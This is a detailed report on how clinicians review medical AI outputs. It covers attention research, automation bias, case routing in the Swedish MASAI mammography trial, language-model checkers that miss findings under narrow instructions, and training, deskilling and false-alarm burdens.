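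Other studies in the review by Hults and colleagues also suggest that the stated task affects what reviewers notice. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading of 60 patients' MRI scans missed known lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. In another study, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists asked to look for melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object.

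One experiment did not find this effect. Doctors read abdominal scans after learning that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched the organ being donated more thoroughly, but found no more abnormalities in it than in the other organ. Overall, they found only 44% of the abnormalities. Each doctor saw several abnormal scans, so they may have learned from the early ones to look everywhere.

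The closest evidence on technology comes from an experiment in which surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model cadaver. The cadaver contained two surprises, a loose screw and an optic nerve in a dangerous position. Of the 17 participants who used an ordinary display, 12 noticed at least one surprise. The other 15 used a display that outlined important structures on the picture. They steered more accurately, but only one of them noticed either surprise.

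The aid improved performance on its own task, but people noticed less outside it, which is the pattern a hospital should worry about with a narrow model. However, an outline drawn over a surgeon's view is quite different from a flag in a radiologist's queue. In a larger experiment where 73 surgeons and trainees only watched a video of an operation, similar overlays did not substantially change what they noticed.

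There is therefore very little direct evidence on whether reviewers notice diseases outside an AI model's task. General research on attention gives good reason to expect that they will miss some, but it cannot show what share they would catch when using a particular model.

### Reminders, second questions and checklists

An incidental finding is an abnormality that may matter clinically but is not what the doctor is looking for. One review estimated that 24% of medical images contain at least one, though many need no treatment. Remedies for missed findings are difficult to test on busy radiologists, so *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020) used volunteers without medical training.

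The volunteers memorised pictures of three particular objects and the names of three categories, such as "animals" or "hats". They then searched displays of up to 12 objects for anything on either list. The pictures stood for the suspected diagnosis and the categories for incidental findings. Unlike the radiologists who missed the gorilla, the volunteers knew they had to report both.

They still missed about 30% of the category targets. After every ten displays or so, the researchers inserted a reminder, a display with a red box around one object, usually a category target. The volunteers identified the boxed targets almost perfectly but missed as many as before when they had to search. When they had to remember only one picture and one category, the miss rate was still 26%, so forgetting was not the main cause.

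Next, the researchers asked two questions about each display, first about the pictures and then about the categories. This resembles a report form with an "anything else?" box at the end. The volunteers missed 35% of the category targets, compared with 7% of the pictured objects. They took a little over two seconds to answer the first question and about one second to answer the second, which suggests that their second search was cursory.

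A full checklist worked better. The volunteers had to click "yes" or "no" for each of the six targets on every display, and they missed about 18% of the category targets. The checklist may not explain all of the improvement, because category targets appeared on 18% of the displays in this version and only 10% in the others, and people find common targets more easily. The checklist also raised the time per display to about 8.5 seconds. The researchers expect clinicians to reject a form that requires an answer for every possible incidental finding in a lung or an abdomen.

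Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, showed people which areas they had already examined and found no useful improvement across six experiments. This fits the gorilla result, since knowing that you have looked somewhere does not help if you failed to recognise what was there.

These experiments used small groups of volunteers looking for everyday objects, so the percentages do not apply to hospitals. But the checklist result agrees with the breast-mass experiment, in which radiologists found nearly everything once it was on their list. Both results suggest that asking reviewers about a few specific dangers works better than generally telling them to stay alert.

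### Does the software free attention for other findings?

Radiologists have an advantage over the volunteers because, as Wu and Wolfe point out, they train to detect incidental findings and may have search routines for finding them. A radiologist who always checks the bones after the lungs does not depend on noticing a fracture by chance. Software that helps with the marked task could also leave more time for such routines.

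One result in the surgical research supports the idea that a lighter task helps. In the video experiment, only 3 of the 39 participants who had to count the movements of two instruments noticed a swab left at the edge of the picture, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. But a radiologist using AI still has a task to perform, and marks add to the work. AuntMinnie reports that in the study by Taib and colleagues, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases without marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

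Eye-tracking studies conflict on where radiologists look when they have AI support. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. According to *Sharper Screening*, the radiologists looked at the lesions for 5.4 seconds with AI and 4.4 seconds without it, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast with AI and 11.1% without it.

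A small study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the reverse. When the software drew boxes around suspected lesions, radiologists found the lesions sooner and then looked at more of the lungs. They also spent longer on each X-ray, so time saved by the software does not explain the wider search. Neither study tested whether radiologists noticed diseases outside the software's task, and the gorilla study shows that people can look at something without noticing it.

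The MASAI trial gave most mammograms one reader instead of two, which cut the screen-reading workload by almost half. The radiologists did not spend the time saved looking longer at the same images, and those mammograms lost a second reader who might have noticed something the software could not mark.

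## Choosing how the review is organised

Giving most mammograms one reader instead of two is one of several decisions a hospital makes about how to organise review before it switches a model on. Staff also have to decide whether the reviewer judges a case before or after seeing the model's output, which cases a reviewer sees, what appears on the screen, and who checks the reviewer.

### Who judges first

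The argument for cognitive forcing is that reviewers who have already committed to an answer can compare the model's answer with their own. A recent experiment on skin disease led by Orson Xu supports this. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses in plain language. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that people deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Physicians also did this, and deferred most when the explanation came first.

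The heart-sound experiment suggests the opposite. In its last block, where every label was wrong, doctors who had to answer before seeing the label caught fewer errors than doctors who saw the label first.

Chance could explain the conflict, since the heart-sound difference was not statistically significant and came from a block with other problems. If both results are real, differences in skill are a plausible explanation. Answering first protects doctors only if they have good reason to stick to their answer. In the skin experiment, experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than medical students did, and most of the heart-sound participants were students or junior doctors. Someone who answers first and then repeatedly sees a contradictory label may conclude that their own ear is at fault. The contradiction is less obvious to someone who sees the label first. This explanation would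 fit the fall in confidence in the group that answered first, though nobody has tested it directly.

The skin tool was also more persuasive, because it gave a fluent argument while the heart-sound classifier gave one word. An argument read first can shape what a doctor looks for more than the word "normal" can. A hospital could test both explanations by having experienced and inexperienced staff review the same cases, with the tool's output shown before or after their own assessment, and with or without its reasoning.

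Such a test should count caught errors, because the damage may not show in overall accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a doctor working unaided is right in 75% of cases, a model is right in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree in 300 of 1,000 cases, with the model right in 225 and the doctor right in 75.

| | Doctor switches in 60% of disagreements | Doctor switches in 80% |
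|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 840 | 870 |
| Model's 100 errors caught | 30 | 15 |

When the doctor defers more, accuracy rises but the catch rate halves. The skin experiment may show a similar tradeoff. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, and that they deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first.

Recording a radiologist's first answer also helps the hospital investigate errors, whether or not it improves accuracy. If a radiologist misses a bleed, the hospital can tell whether they never noticed it or noticed it and then gave way to the software, two failures that need different remedies.

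The wording of the first question can affect whether the radiologist notices unanticipated risks. If the screen asks "Bleeding: yes or no?", the radiologist commits to a view only on bleeding. Writing a short report on the whole scan before seeing the model's result gives the radiologist a chance to notice a tumour as well. This is an inference from the experiments on narrow instructions and missed breast masses. The report also takes more of the radiologist's time.

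Some tools make an independent first judgement difficult. A bleed detector reorders the queue before anyone reads the scan, so a radiologist can often guess the result from the scan's position. A sepsis alarm is usually the reason the nurse is looking at the patient.

### Which cases the model hands over

Deferral means that the model passes a case to a human without answering it. It works in three steps.

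1. The software calculates a number for each case. This may be a confidence score, based on how close the model's probability is to 0% or 100%, or a measure of how far the inputs lie from the training data.
2. It compares that number with a threshold chosen by the developer or the hospital.
3. If the case falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the software withholds its answer and sends the case to a named person or queue.

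A confidence score is the easier of the two to build, but it can be high for exactly the wrong cases. Take an invented bleed detector with a single input, b, the brightness of the brightest patch inside the skull. Fresh blood looks brighter than brain on a CT scan. Training has produced this formula:

probability of a bleed = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2(b − 55)))

The hospital tells the software to hand over any scan with a probability between 10% and 90%.

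| Scan | b | Probability of a bleed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal brain | 35 | 2% | Cleared |
| Faint fresh bleed | 52 | 35% | Handed to a radiologist |
| Obvious fresh bleed | 70 | 95% | Flagged |
| Surgical staple | 2,000 | Almost 100% | Flagged as a bleed |
| Three-week-old bleed | 35 | 2% | Cleared |

The model gives its most confident answer in the table for the staple, even though the training scans contained no staples. The formula measures only how far a scan lies from the dividing line at 55, and the staple is very far from it. The old bleed is more dangerous. Blood darkens over the weeks after a fall, and here it is no brighter than the surrounding brain, so the model clears the scan with 98% confidence.

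If the hospital hands over every scan the model scores between 1% and 99%, a radiologist will see that patient's old bleed but will also have to read every normal scan, which is too much extra work.

An unfamiliar-input detector does better with the staple. If b ranged from 30 to 90 in training, a value of 2,000 is far outside that range, and the software can hand the scan to a person. But 35 is within the range, so the old bleed passes this check too. A real network uses thousands of features, and some of them might reflect that the brain looks lopsided. The detector can still miss a dangerous case that resembles ordinary ones in the features it measures. It cannot detect a danger that depends on information missing from the input, such as a patient's fainting, which does not appear in a heart recording.

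Detectors are more promising for spotting changes of equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a model that read 100 slides of thyroid cells. Its AUC was 0.978 on images from a slide scanner and 0.895 on smartphone photographs of the same slides. The photographs all differ from scanner images, so a detector has a fair chance of spotting them. The developers instead varied the colours of the training images, which raised the smartphone AUC to 0.960.

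The hospital also has to decide what happens to the cases that the model doesn't defer to a human. If no human sees them, nobody can use information about those patients that the model lacks. The bleeding-score policy had this problem because it settled most cases by rule. Deferral is much safer when every case gets some human attention and the model decides only how much.

### The Swedish mammography trial

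MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial, tested an arrangement of that kind. It randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The readers were also told to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

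The full results are in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

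| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 29% more detected cancers and 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra detections may be overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, because 23 of the 76 extra cancers were still confined to where they began. But Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade confined cancers.

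Interval cancers are the stricter test because they include the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Their rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval is below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set in advance, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

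*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,000 women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows why the routing worked. It breaks down the AI group by score.

| Risk score | Mammograms | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 |

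A second reader is far more useful in a group where one mammogram in 14 shows a cancer than in a group where about one in 5,000 does. The software sorted the mammograms well enough to direct second readers to the group where cancers were concentrated.

The table counts only cancers that somebody found, so it makes the score look better than it is. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined earlier mammograms from women who later had interval cancers. The version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to only 45.0% of them. A newer version raised this share from 87.1% to 93.5% for cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but did not raise it for interval cancers (44.5%). Under the MASAI rule, most of the women with interval cancers would have had a single reader.

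A second reader would often have made no difference to women with interval cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 such women. The radiologists could see nothing abnormal in 82 cases (69%), even in hindsight. Reorganising the readers could not have helped these women, because the information needed was not in the images.

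Three features of the trial's design are worth copying. A radiologist read every mammogram. When the software failed to process one, which happened 342 times, it went to the standard two readers, so a technical fault led to more human attention. In the safety analysis, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

### What the trial can say about other dangers

Breast screening suits this kind of trial because it targets a single disease, biopsies confirm who has it, and most missed cancers eventually appear in a cancer registry. A trial of unanticipated risks would have none of these advantages, but the trial papers contain two small pieces of evidence about how readers handled information outside the software's task.

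Transpara analyses images, so its score cannot reflect a lump that a woman has felt and reported to staff. In the safety analysis, such symptoms were the reason for 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9, and for 11 of the 416 among women with a score of 10. Readers were evidently willing to act on information the model lacked, even when the score was reassuring. A recall is only an invitation to further tests, so the figures do not show how often the readers were right.

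The other trace is lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system that the software was not looking for. Enlarged lymph nodes on a mammogram are sometimes a sign of it. Radiologists recalled five women in the full trial who turned out to have lymphoma, four in the AI group and one in the other. So readers using AI did notice an illness outside its task, but five cases are far too few to compare the two arrangements. The analysis excluded these women because the trial was about breast cancer.

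The trial also did not count lymphomas that the readers missed, because an interval cancer is by definition a primary breast cancer. Every figure in the results table would have been the same even if AI-supported reading had halved the number of lymphomas noticed.

In the safety analysis, 92% of the mammograms had scores of 1 to 9 and therefore had one reader instead of two. For breast cancer that was a small loss, because the score put most of the cancers in the other 8%. For a disease unrelated to the score, assigning second readers this way is no better than assigning them at random. Suppose each radiologist notices such a disease 60% of the time, and that their misses are unrelated. Two readers would notice 84% of cases. Under the MASAI rule, the figure would be 0.92 × 60% + 0.08 × 84%, or about 62%. The real loss is probably smaller, since two radiologists tend to overlook the same things,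 but the trial gives no way to measure it.

Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* points out that the trial was also limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and that it collected no data on ethnicity.

### What appears on the screen

The MASAI team showed readers the risk score from the start but the marks only after a first reading. Mammograms with scores below 8 had no marks, because the researchers feared that too many marks would disturb the reading and increase false alarms.

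Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score early to make use of human bias. They expected radiologists to be more cautious about clearing a high-risk mammogram and about recalling a woman with a low-risk one. Both shifts are useful for breast cancer, but a low score may also make a radiologist less watchful for a disease the score does not cover. The trial tested the scores, marks and routing together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

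A hospital can also hide the AI's result from radiologists while they read the images. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram this way, and the software acted as a third reader. If its score passed a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this did better than conventional reading. Because the AI cannot bias the first two readings and does not replace a human reader, this arrangement should do the least harm to the detection of other diseases. However, it does not save reading time, and hospitals often buy the software to save time.

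Explanations of a model's output can improve or worsen a reviewer's judgement. In the skin experiment, they raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Xu argues that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. Heatmaps did little to help hospital doctors when the model was biased. All such explanations are limited in revealing unanticipated risks because they describe how the model used its inputs and omit information it never received.

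A statement of scope, such as "No bleeding found. Tumours, fractures and strokes not assessed", would address that gap more directly. It takes a second to read and removes the ambiguity of "normal" in the heart-sound experiment. It should name only the few dangers that matter most for the patients concerned, since a radiologist who sees the same 15 exclusions on every scan will stop reading them. The text could also depend on the request form, so that "fall, on blood thinners" adds a reminder about old bleeds. The checklist experiments suggest that specific prompts like these help, but a hospital should test them on its own radiologists before relying on them.

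### A second human opinion

European guidelines recommend two readers for screening mammograms, and Lång and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which the second reader detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. How much a second reader helps depends on how often they miss the same tumours as the first. If two readers each miss 30% of tumours, both will miss 9% if their misses are unrelated, but the full 30% if they overlook the same ones.

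Advice from a colleague influences a reviewer much as advice from software does. In an earlier experiment cited in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026), physicians received advice about chest X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human colleague. Under both labels, they performed roughly 40% worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice. In the region where MASAI took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. A second reader is therefore a better check if they make their own judgement before seeing the first reader's.

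Giving the second reader a different question may help even more. Most radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules missed the large breast mass, and a second reader with the same instructions could easily miss it too. A hospital that uses a bleed detector could ask the second reader to look for problems other than bleeding.

Few hospitals have the staff to ask that about every scan.

### General-purpose AI as a second checker

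General-purpose AI could check large numbers of patients for conditions that a narrow model was not built to detect. Unlike a narrow model, a large language model can read notes, test results and scan reports and name almost any disease. By 2026, such systems were diagnosing difficult cases better than doctors in several tests.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the most striking of these results in October. The system, MAI-DxO, started with a patient's initial complaint, then asked questions and ordered tests before making a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO was right on 83.2% of 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency cases, it was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 46.8%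 for the physicians. The physicians could consult reference works, and their tests would have cost two to three times as much as MAI-DxO's.

Another study, published in *Science* in April, used real emergency-department cases. In one, an OpenAI model read a patient's records and suggested that a history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, explained the symptoms. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model was correct. A heart-sound classifier could not have made that connection, because it doesn't take records as input and lupus isn't one of its outputs.

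These results make general-purpose AI a serious candidate for the job, but they do not show whether it will report a danger that nobody asked about. MAI-DxO had the open-ended task of working out what was wrong with a patient, whereas a hospital that connects a language model to its bleed detector may give the model a much narrower task, such as "check whether this bleed flag is correct".

Shin tested this with 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule together with a life-threatening finding, such as air trapped in the chest and compressing the lung. Four models read every case under each of three instructions. The table shows how often they mentioned the life-threatening finding.

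| Model | "Report all clinically significant findings" | "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" | "Report only the nodule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | About 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 100% | 53% | 0% |

The middle column is the worrying one, because a busy doctor could easily make that request without meaning to exclude anything. The models usually did the nodule work-up competently, so they would have scored well on a test of nodule reports.

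Three stronger models differed sharply on a subset of 24 cases. The danger never appeared in GPT-5's replies under either narrow instruction, although many of those replies were empty, leaving only nine usable pairs for the work-up request. It appeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies in at most 9% of cases and in Claude Opus 4.8's in 83% to 96%, even when the instruction forbade mentioning it. Newer models will have different rates, so a hospital has to test the model it plans to use with the exact instruction it plans to give.

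The length of a reply seems to affect whether it mentions the danger. Replies to a single narrow question averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned it, while replies to an open request averaged 1,770 characters. A checker confined to a one-line box on the radiologist's screen might therefore leave out the danger it was meant to report.

Shin then tested a remedy in which a second model checked the first one's work. GPT-4o mini wrote narrow reports on the 24 cases and missed the danger every time. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report with the original description of the scan, and told it to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It flagged the missed danger in all 24 cases. When asked for a nodule work-up, the same model had mentioned the danger in only about half of them, so the improvement came largely from changing what it was asked.

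On 24 matching cases with no hidden danger, the checker raised three false alerts. None reported an emergency that wasn't there. One was an objection to the advice about the nodule, and two were about missing statements that something was absent or unchanged.

With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 86% and the false-alert rate anywhere from 3% to 32%. The task was also much easier than finding a problem on a scan, because the dangerous finding was already stated in words and the models only had to report it. Shin did place a star or a faint disc on chest images, and models counting ribs often failed to mention it, but these were artificial shapes, not signs of disease. A pilot on real X-rays found similar omissions but could not measure them reliably. Language models also graded the answers, with only spot checks by a human.

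False alerts would become a burden in ordinary use. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 head scans show a serious danger that the radiologist has overlooked, and the checker catches all 10. At Shin's false-alert rate, it would also raise about 124 false alerts, so only one alert in 13 would be real. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) warns that false positives quickly overload human reviewers. It proposes that a cheap model screen everything, a stronger one re-examine the doubtful cases, and people review only those that are still unresolved or high-risk. That would reduce the number of alerts, but the paper reports no trial of this approach, and the later stages cannot catch a danger that the first model fails to pass on.

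General-purpose AI also misses some of what a narrow model misses. In the Microsoft study, a second AI agent answered MAI-DxO's questions from existing records, so somebody had already asked those patients the important questions and written down the answers. *Microsoft says its AI shows 'higher diagnostic accuracy' than doctors in tests* (2026) notes that real care depends on details absent from prepared case files. The study also scored the diagnosis of each case, not whether the AI noticed a second, unrelated danger in a patient whose main problem was already clear.

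The evidence so far favours using such a checker after the radiologist has written a first report, because a fluent argument from the checker could steer the reading, as it did with physicians in the skin experiment. The checker should be given the patient's notes, and the scan if the model can read one, and be asked for anything dangerous that the report leaves out. For the patient who fell three weeks ago, a checker that finds a prescription for blood thinners in the notes can prompt the radiologist to look again for an old bleed. If the notes mention neither the fall nor the drug, it can at most prompt someone to ask the patient.

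## Giving reviewers time, skill, authority and fair responsibility

A prompt to look again for an old bleed is useful only if the radiologist has a few minutes to reopen the scan, knows what old blood looks like, and can change the report without asking permission, and most of these conditions depend on the hospital.

### Two accounts of what a reviewer needs

In a 2026 commentary, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement does not by itself amount to oversight. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they name four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene. They want hospitals to build in these conditions from when they buy a model until they retire it, rather than rely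 on each clinician to stay vigilant.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, started from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They asked what a person needs in order to do that reliably, and settled on four things:

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power, and neither does an objection that the department ignores by default.
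- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would avert it.
- Self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

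The table matches the two lists and adds what experiments have found about each condition.

| Van de Sande and colleagues | Sterz and colleagues | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Epistemic access | The most direct tests. Heatmaps did little to protect hospital doctors from biased models, and accuracy figures did not stop radiologists misusing an AI's probabilities |
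| Time | Epistemic access, or causal power if the time is extremely short | Little direct evidence. Intensive-care doctors under no time pressure still failed to stop 17% of unsafe doses |
| Authority | Causal power | Two of 38 intensive-care doctors accepted an unsafe dose after a simulated nurse pressed them |
| Practical ability to intervene | Causal power | Little direct evidence |
| No counterpart | Self-control | Little direct evidence |
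| No counterpart | Fitting intentions | Little direct evidence |

Under both accounts, reviewers need more than formal authority. The accounts differ on what reviewers must know, which matters for unanticipated risks. A radiologist can know everything about a bleed detector without knowing that the patient fell three weeks ago. Epistemic access covers the fall because it concerns the whole situation, but "knowledge of the system", read literally, does not.

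Sterz and colleagues also include the reviewer's state of mind. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* lists something similar, "cognitive space", where van de Sande and colleagues list time. A radiologist at the end of a night shift may have ten free minutes but be too tired to concentrate.

Neither list comes from an experiment. Sterz and colleagues offer theirs as a definition and say that establishing which practical measures support which condition will take considerable research.

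### Training doctors to expect errors

Training is the usual remedy for a lack of knowledge. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically.

The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished, along with their usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

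Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received planted errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 percentage points for reasoning (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points for first-choice diagnosis (10.0 to 26.6).

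These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If those physicians matched the first group's 90.5% on the unaltered cases, they must have been right in only about 62% of the altered ones to average about 76% overall. That is close to the 58% catch rate in the heart-sound experiment, though the two tasks have little in common.

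Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. But the effect was still large after 20 hours of general instruction, even though consulting the model was optional.

Any wrong information might have done the same. The trial did not test this, because no group received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague, and no group worked without advice. Earlier evidence supports this possibility. In the chest X-ray experiment that Shin cites, inaccurate advice harmed physicians' performance by about as much when it was labelled as a human colleague's as when it was labelled as an AI's.

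The objection should influence the hospital's choice of remedy, even though it makes no difference to a patient with the wrong diagnosis. If wrong advice misleads doctors whatever its source, a course about AI addresses only part of the problem. A separate source of information about the patient, such as a repeat blood test, may help more.

The trial also involved a language model, whose errors may be more persuasive than a narrow model's, though a narrow model's errors give the doctor less to check. The finding most likely to apply to narrow models is that doctors can know that software makes mistakes and still miss one in the case before them.

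Practice on specific errors is more promising. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system errors during training later identified them better, but note that such measures have had inconsistent benefits. A hospital with a bleed detector could build a session from the Geneva results. Radiologists would read unflagged scans, some normal and others with thin bleeds along the folds of membrane where that detector often failed. A few scans with tumours or fractures would let them practise finding dangers outside the detector's task. The hospital would have to test whether any benefit lasts into a busy shift.

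Training also takes time from people who have little to spare. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* reports that continual "digital literacy" training unduly strains physicians and creates a false sense of security, because they remain non-specialists in software.

### Skills that fade with the software on

A radiologist who can find a detector's misses today may be worse at it after a year of using the detector. The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on live video of the bowel.

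Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using AI routinely. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) describe this 6.0-point drop as a possible sign of dependency. If routine AI use caused the whole drop, doctors working without the software would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients in every 1,000.

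The cause is uncertain because the study was observational. It compared different patients at different times, and the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The confidence interval, from 1.6 to 10.5 points, also allows for a much smaller drop. A stronger study would have some doctors work without the software for several months while others used it, then compare the two groups with it switched off.

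Even a real drop would not directly measure how well these doctors review AI. The study tested them with the software off, whereas a reviewer works with the software on and has to notice what it leaves unmarked. The adenoma figures also can't show whether the doctors became worse at noticing diseases that the software never marks. They may keep that skill because they constantly practice it without help, or they may search the bowel less widely once they are used to following marks.

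Airlines have dealt with similar problems for decades. Ong and colleagues, whose team includes flight-safety staff from Lufthansa, describe the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco in 2013. The pilots relied on an automatic throttle to control speed, did not realise they had set it up wrongly, and let the plane get too slow to stay in the air. Airlines now encourage pilots to fly by hand when the weather is good or the workload is low. European rules also require 48 hours of simulator training every three years.

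Ong and colleagues want something similar in medicine. Clinicians would do at least a set amount of work without AI, and hospitals would measure how well they did it. Simulations would include cases in which the AI fails, and staff who use AI routinely would have occasional unannounced breaks from it. Trainees might not get the tools until they had basic competence, because someone who has never learned to read a scan alone cannot fall back on that skill.

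One doctor's skill is hard to measure. Suppose a doctor's true adenoma detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the hospital compares 100 unaided colonoscopies from before the fall with 100 from after it. The standard error of the difference is about six percentage points, as large as the fall itself, so the hospital could easily see no change or a drop twice as big. It would need to pool results from many doctors, which might reveal a general decline but not which doctors need help.

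If the software helps doctors find more adenomas, patients who have a colonoscopy on a day set aside for unaided practice lose that benefit. Simulations avoid this problem, though a doctor who knows that a case is simulated may search more carefully than usual.

### What false alarms do to a reviewer's time

Many doctors who review AI outputs work in remote reading services, where the pace is high. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists in a US national service that had added a commercial brain-bleed detector to its normal workflow. The table shows the share who agreed with some of the survey's statements.

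| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The tool has reduced my reading time per scan | 10.8% |
| Time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| The tool makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| I trust the output when it agrees with my reading | 50.8% |
| I trust the output when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
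| I examine a scan less thoroughly if the tool calls it negative | 6.2% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the tool | 32.3% |

A detector that is right about nearly every scan can still annoy its users with false alarms. Suppose 30 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and a detector finds 27 of them but also flags 5% of the other 970. It classifies about 95% of the scans correctly, but about 49 of its 76 flags are false.

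The 3.1% figure suggests that few of these radiologists would accept a wrong flag, but also that they would rarely change their minds because of a correct one. A detector cannot help catch a bleed the radiologist missed if the radiologist dismisses its flag.

The 6.2% figure is much less reassuring than it looks. In the breast-screening experiment, readers found far fewer of the unmarked cancers when the AI was on, although their eyes moved in almost the same way. Such readers could honestly report looking as carefully as ever. Del Gaizo and colleagues caution that people may give the answer that sounds most professional, and that the survey measured opinions rather than performance. It also covered one product in one organisation, and dissatisfied radiologists may have been keener to respond.

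Extra checks on unflagged scans can take far more time than false alarms, though false alarms are easier to notice. In the example above, two extra minutes on each of the 49 false flags would take less than two hours. One extra minute on each of the 924 unflagged scans, which include the missed bleeds and most of the tumours, would take more than 15 hours. A hospital could instead limit the extra minute to patients who take blood thinners or have recently fallen, if the scan request includes that information.

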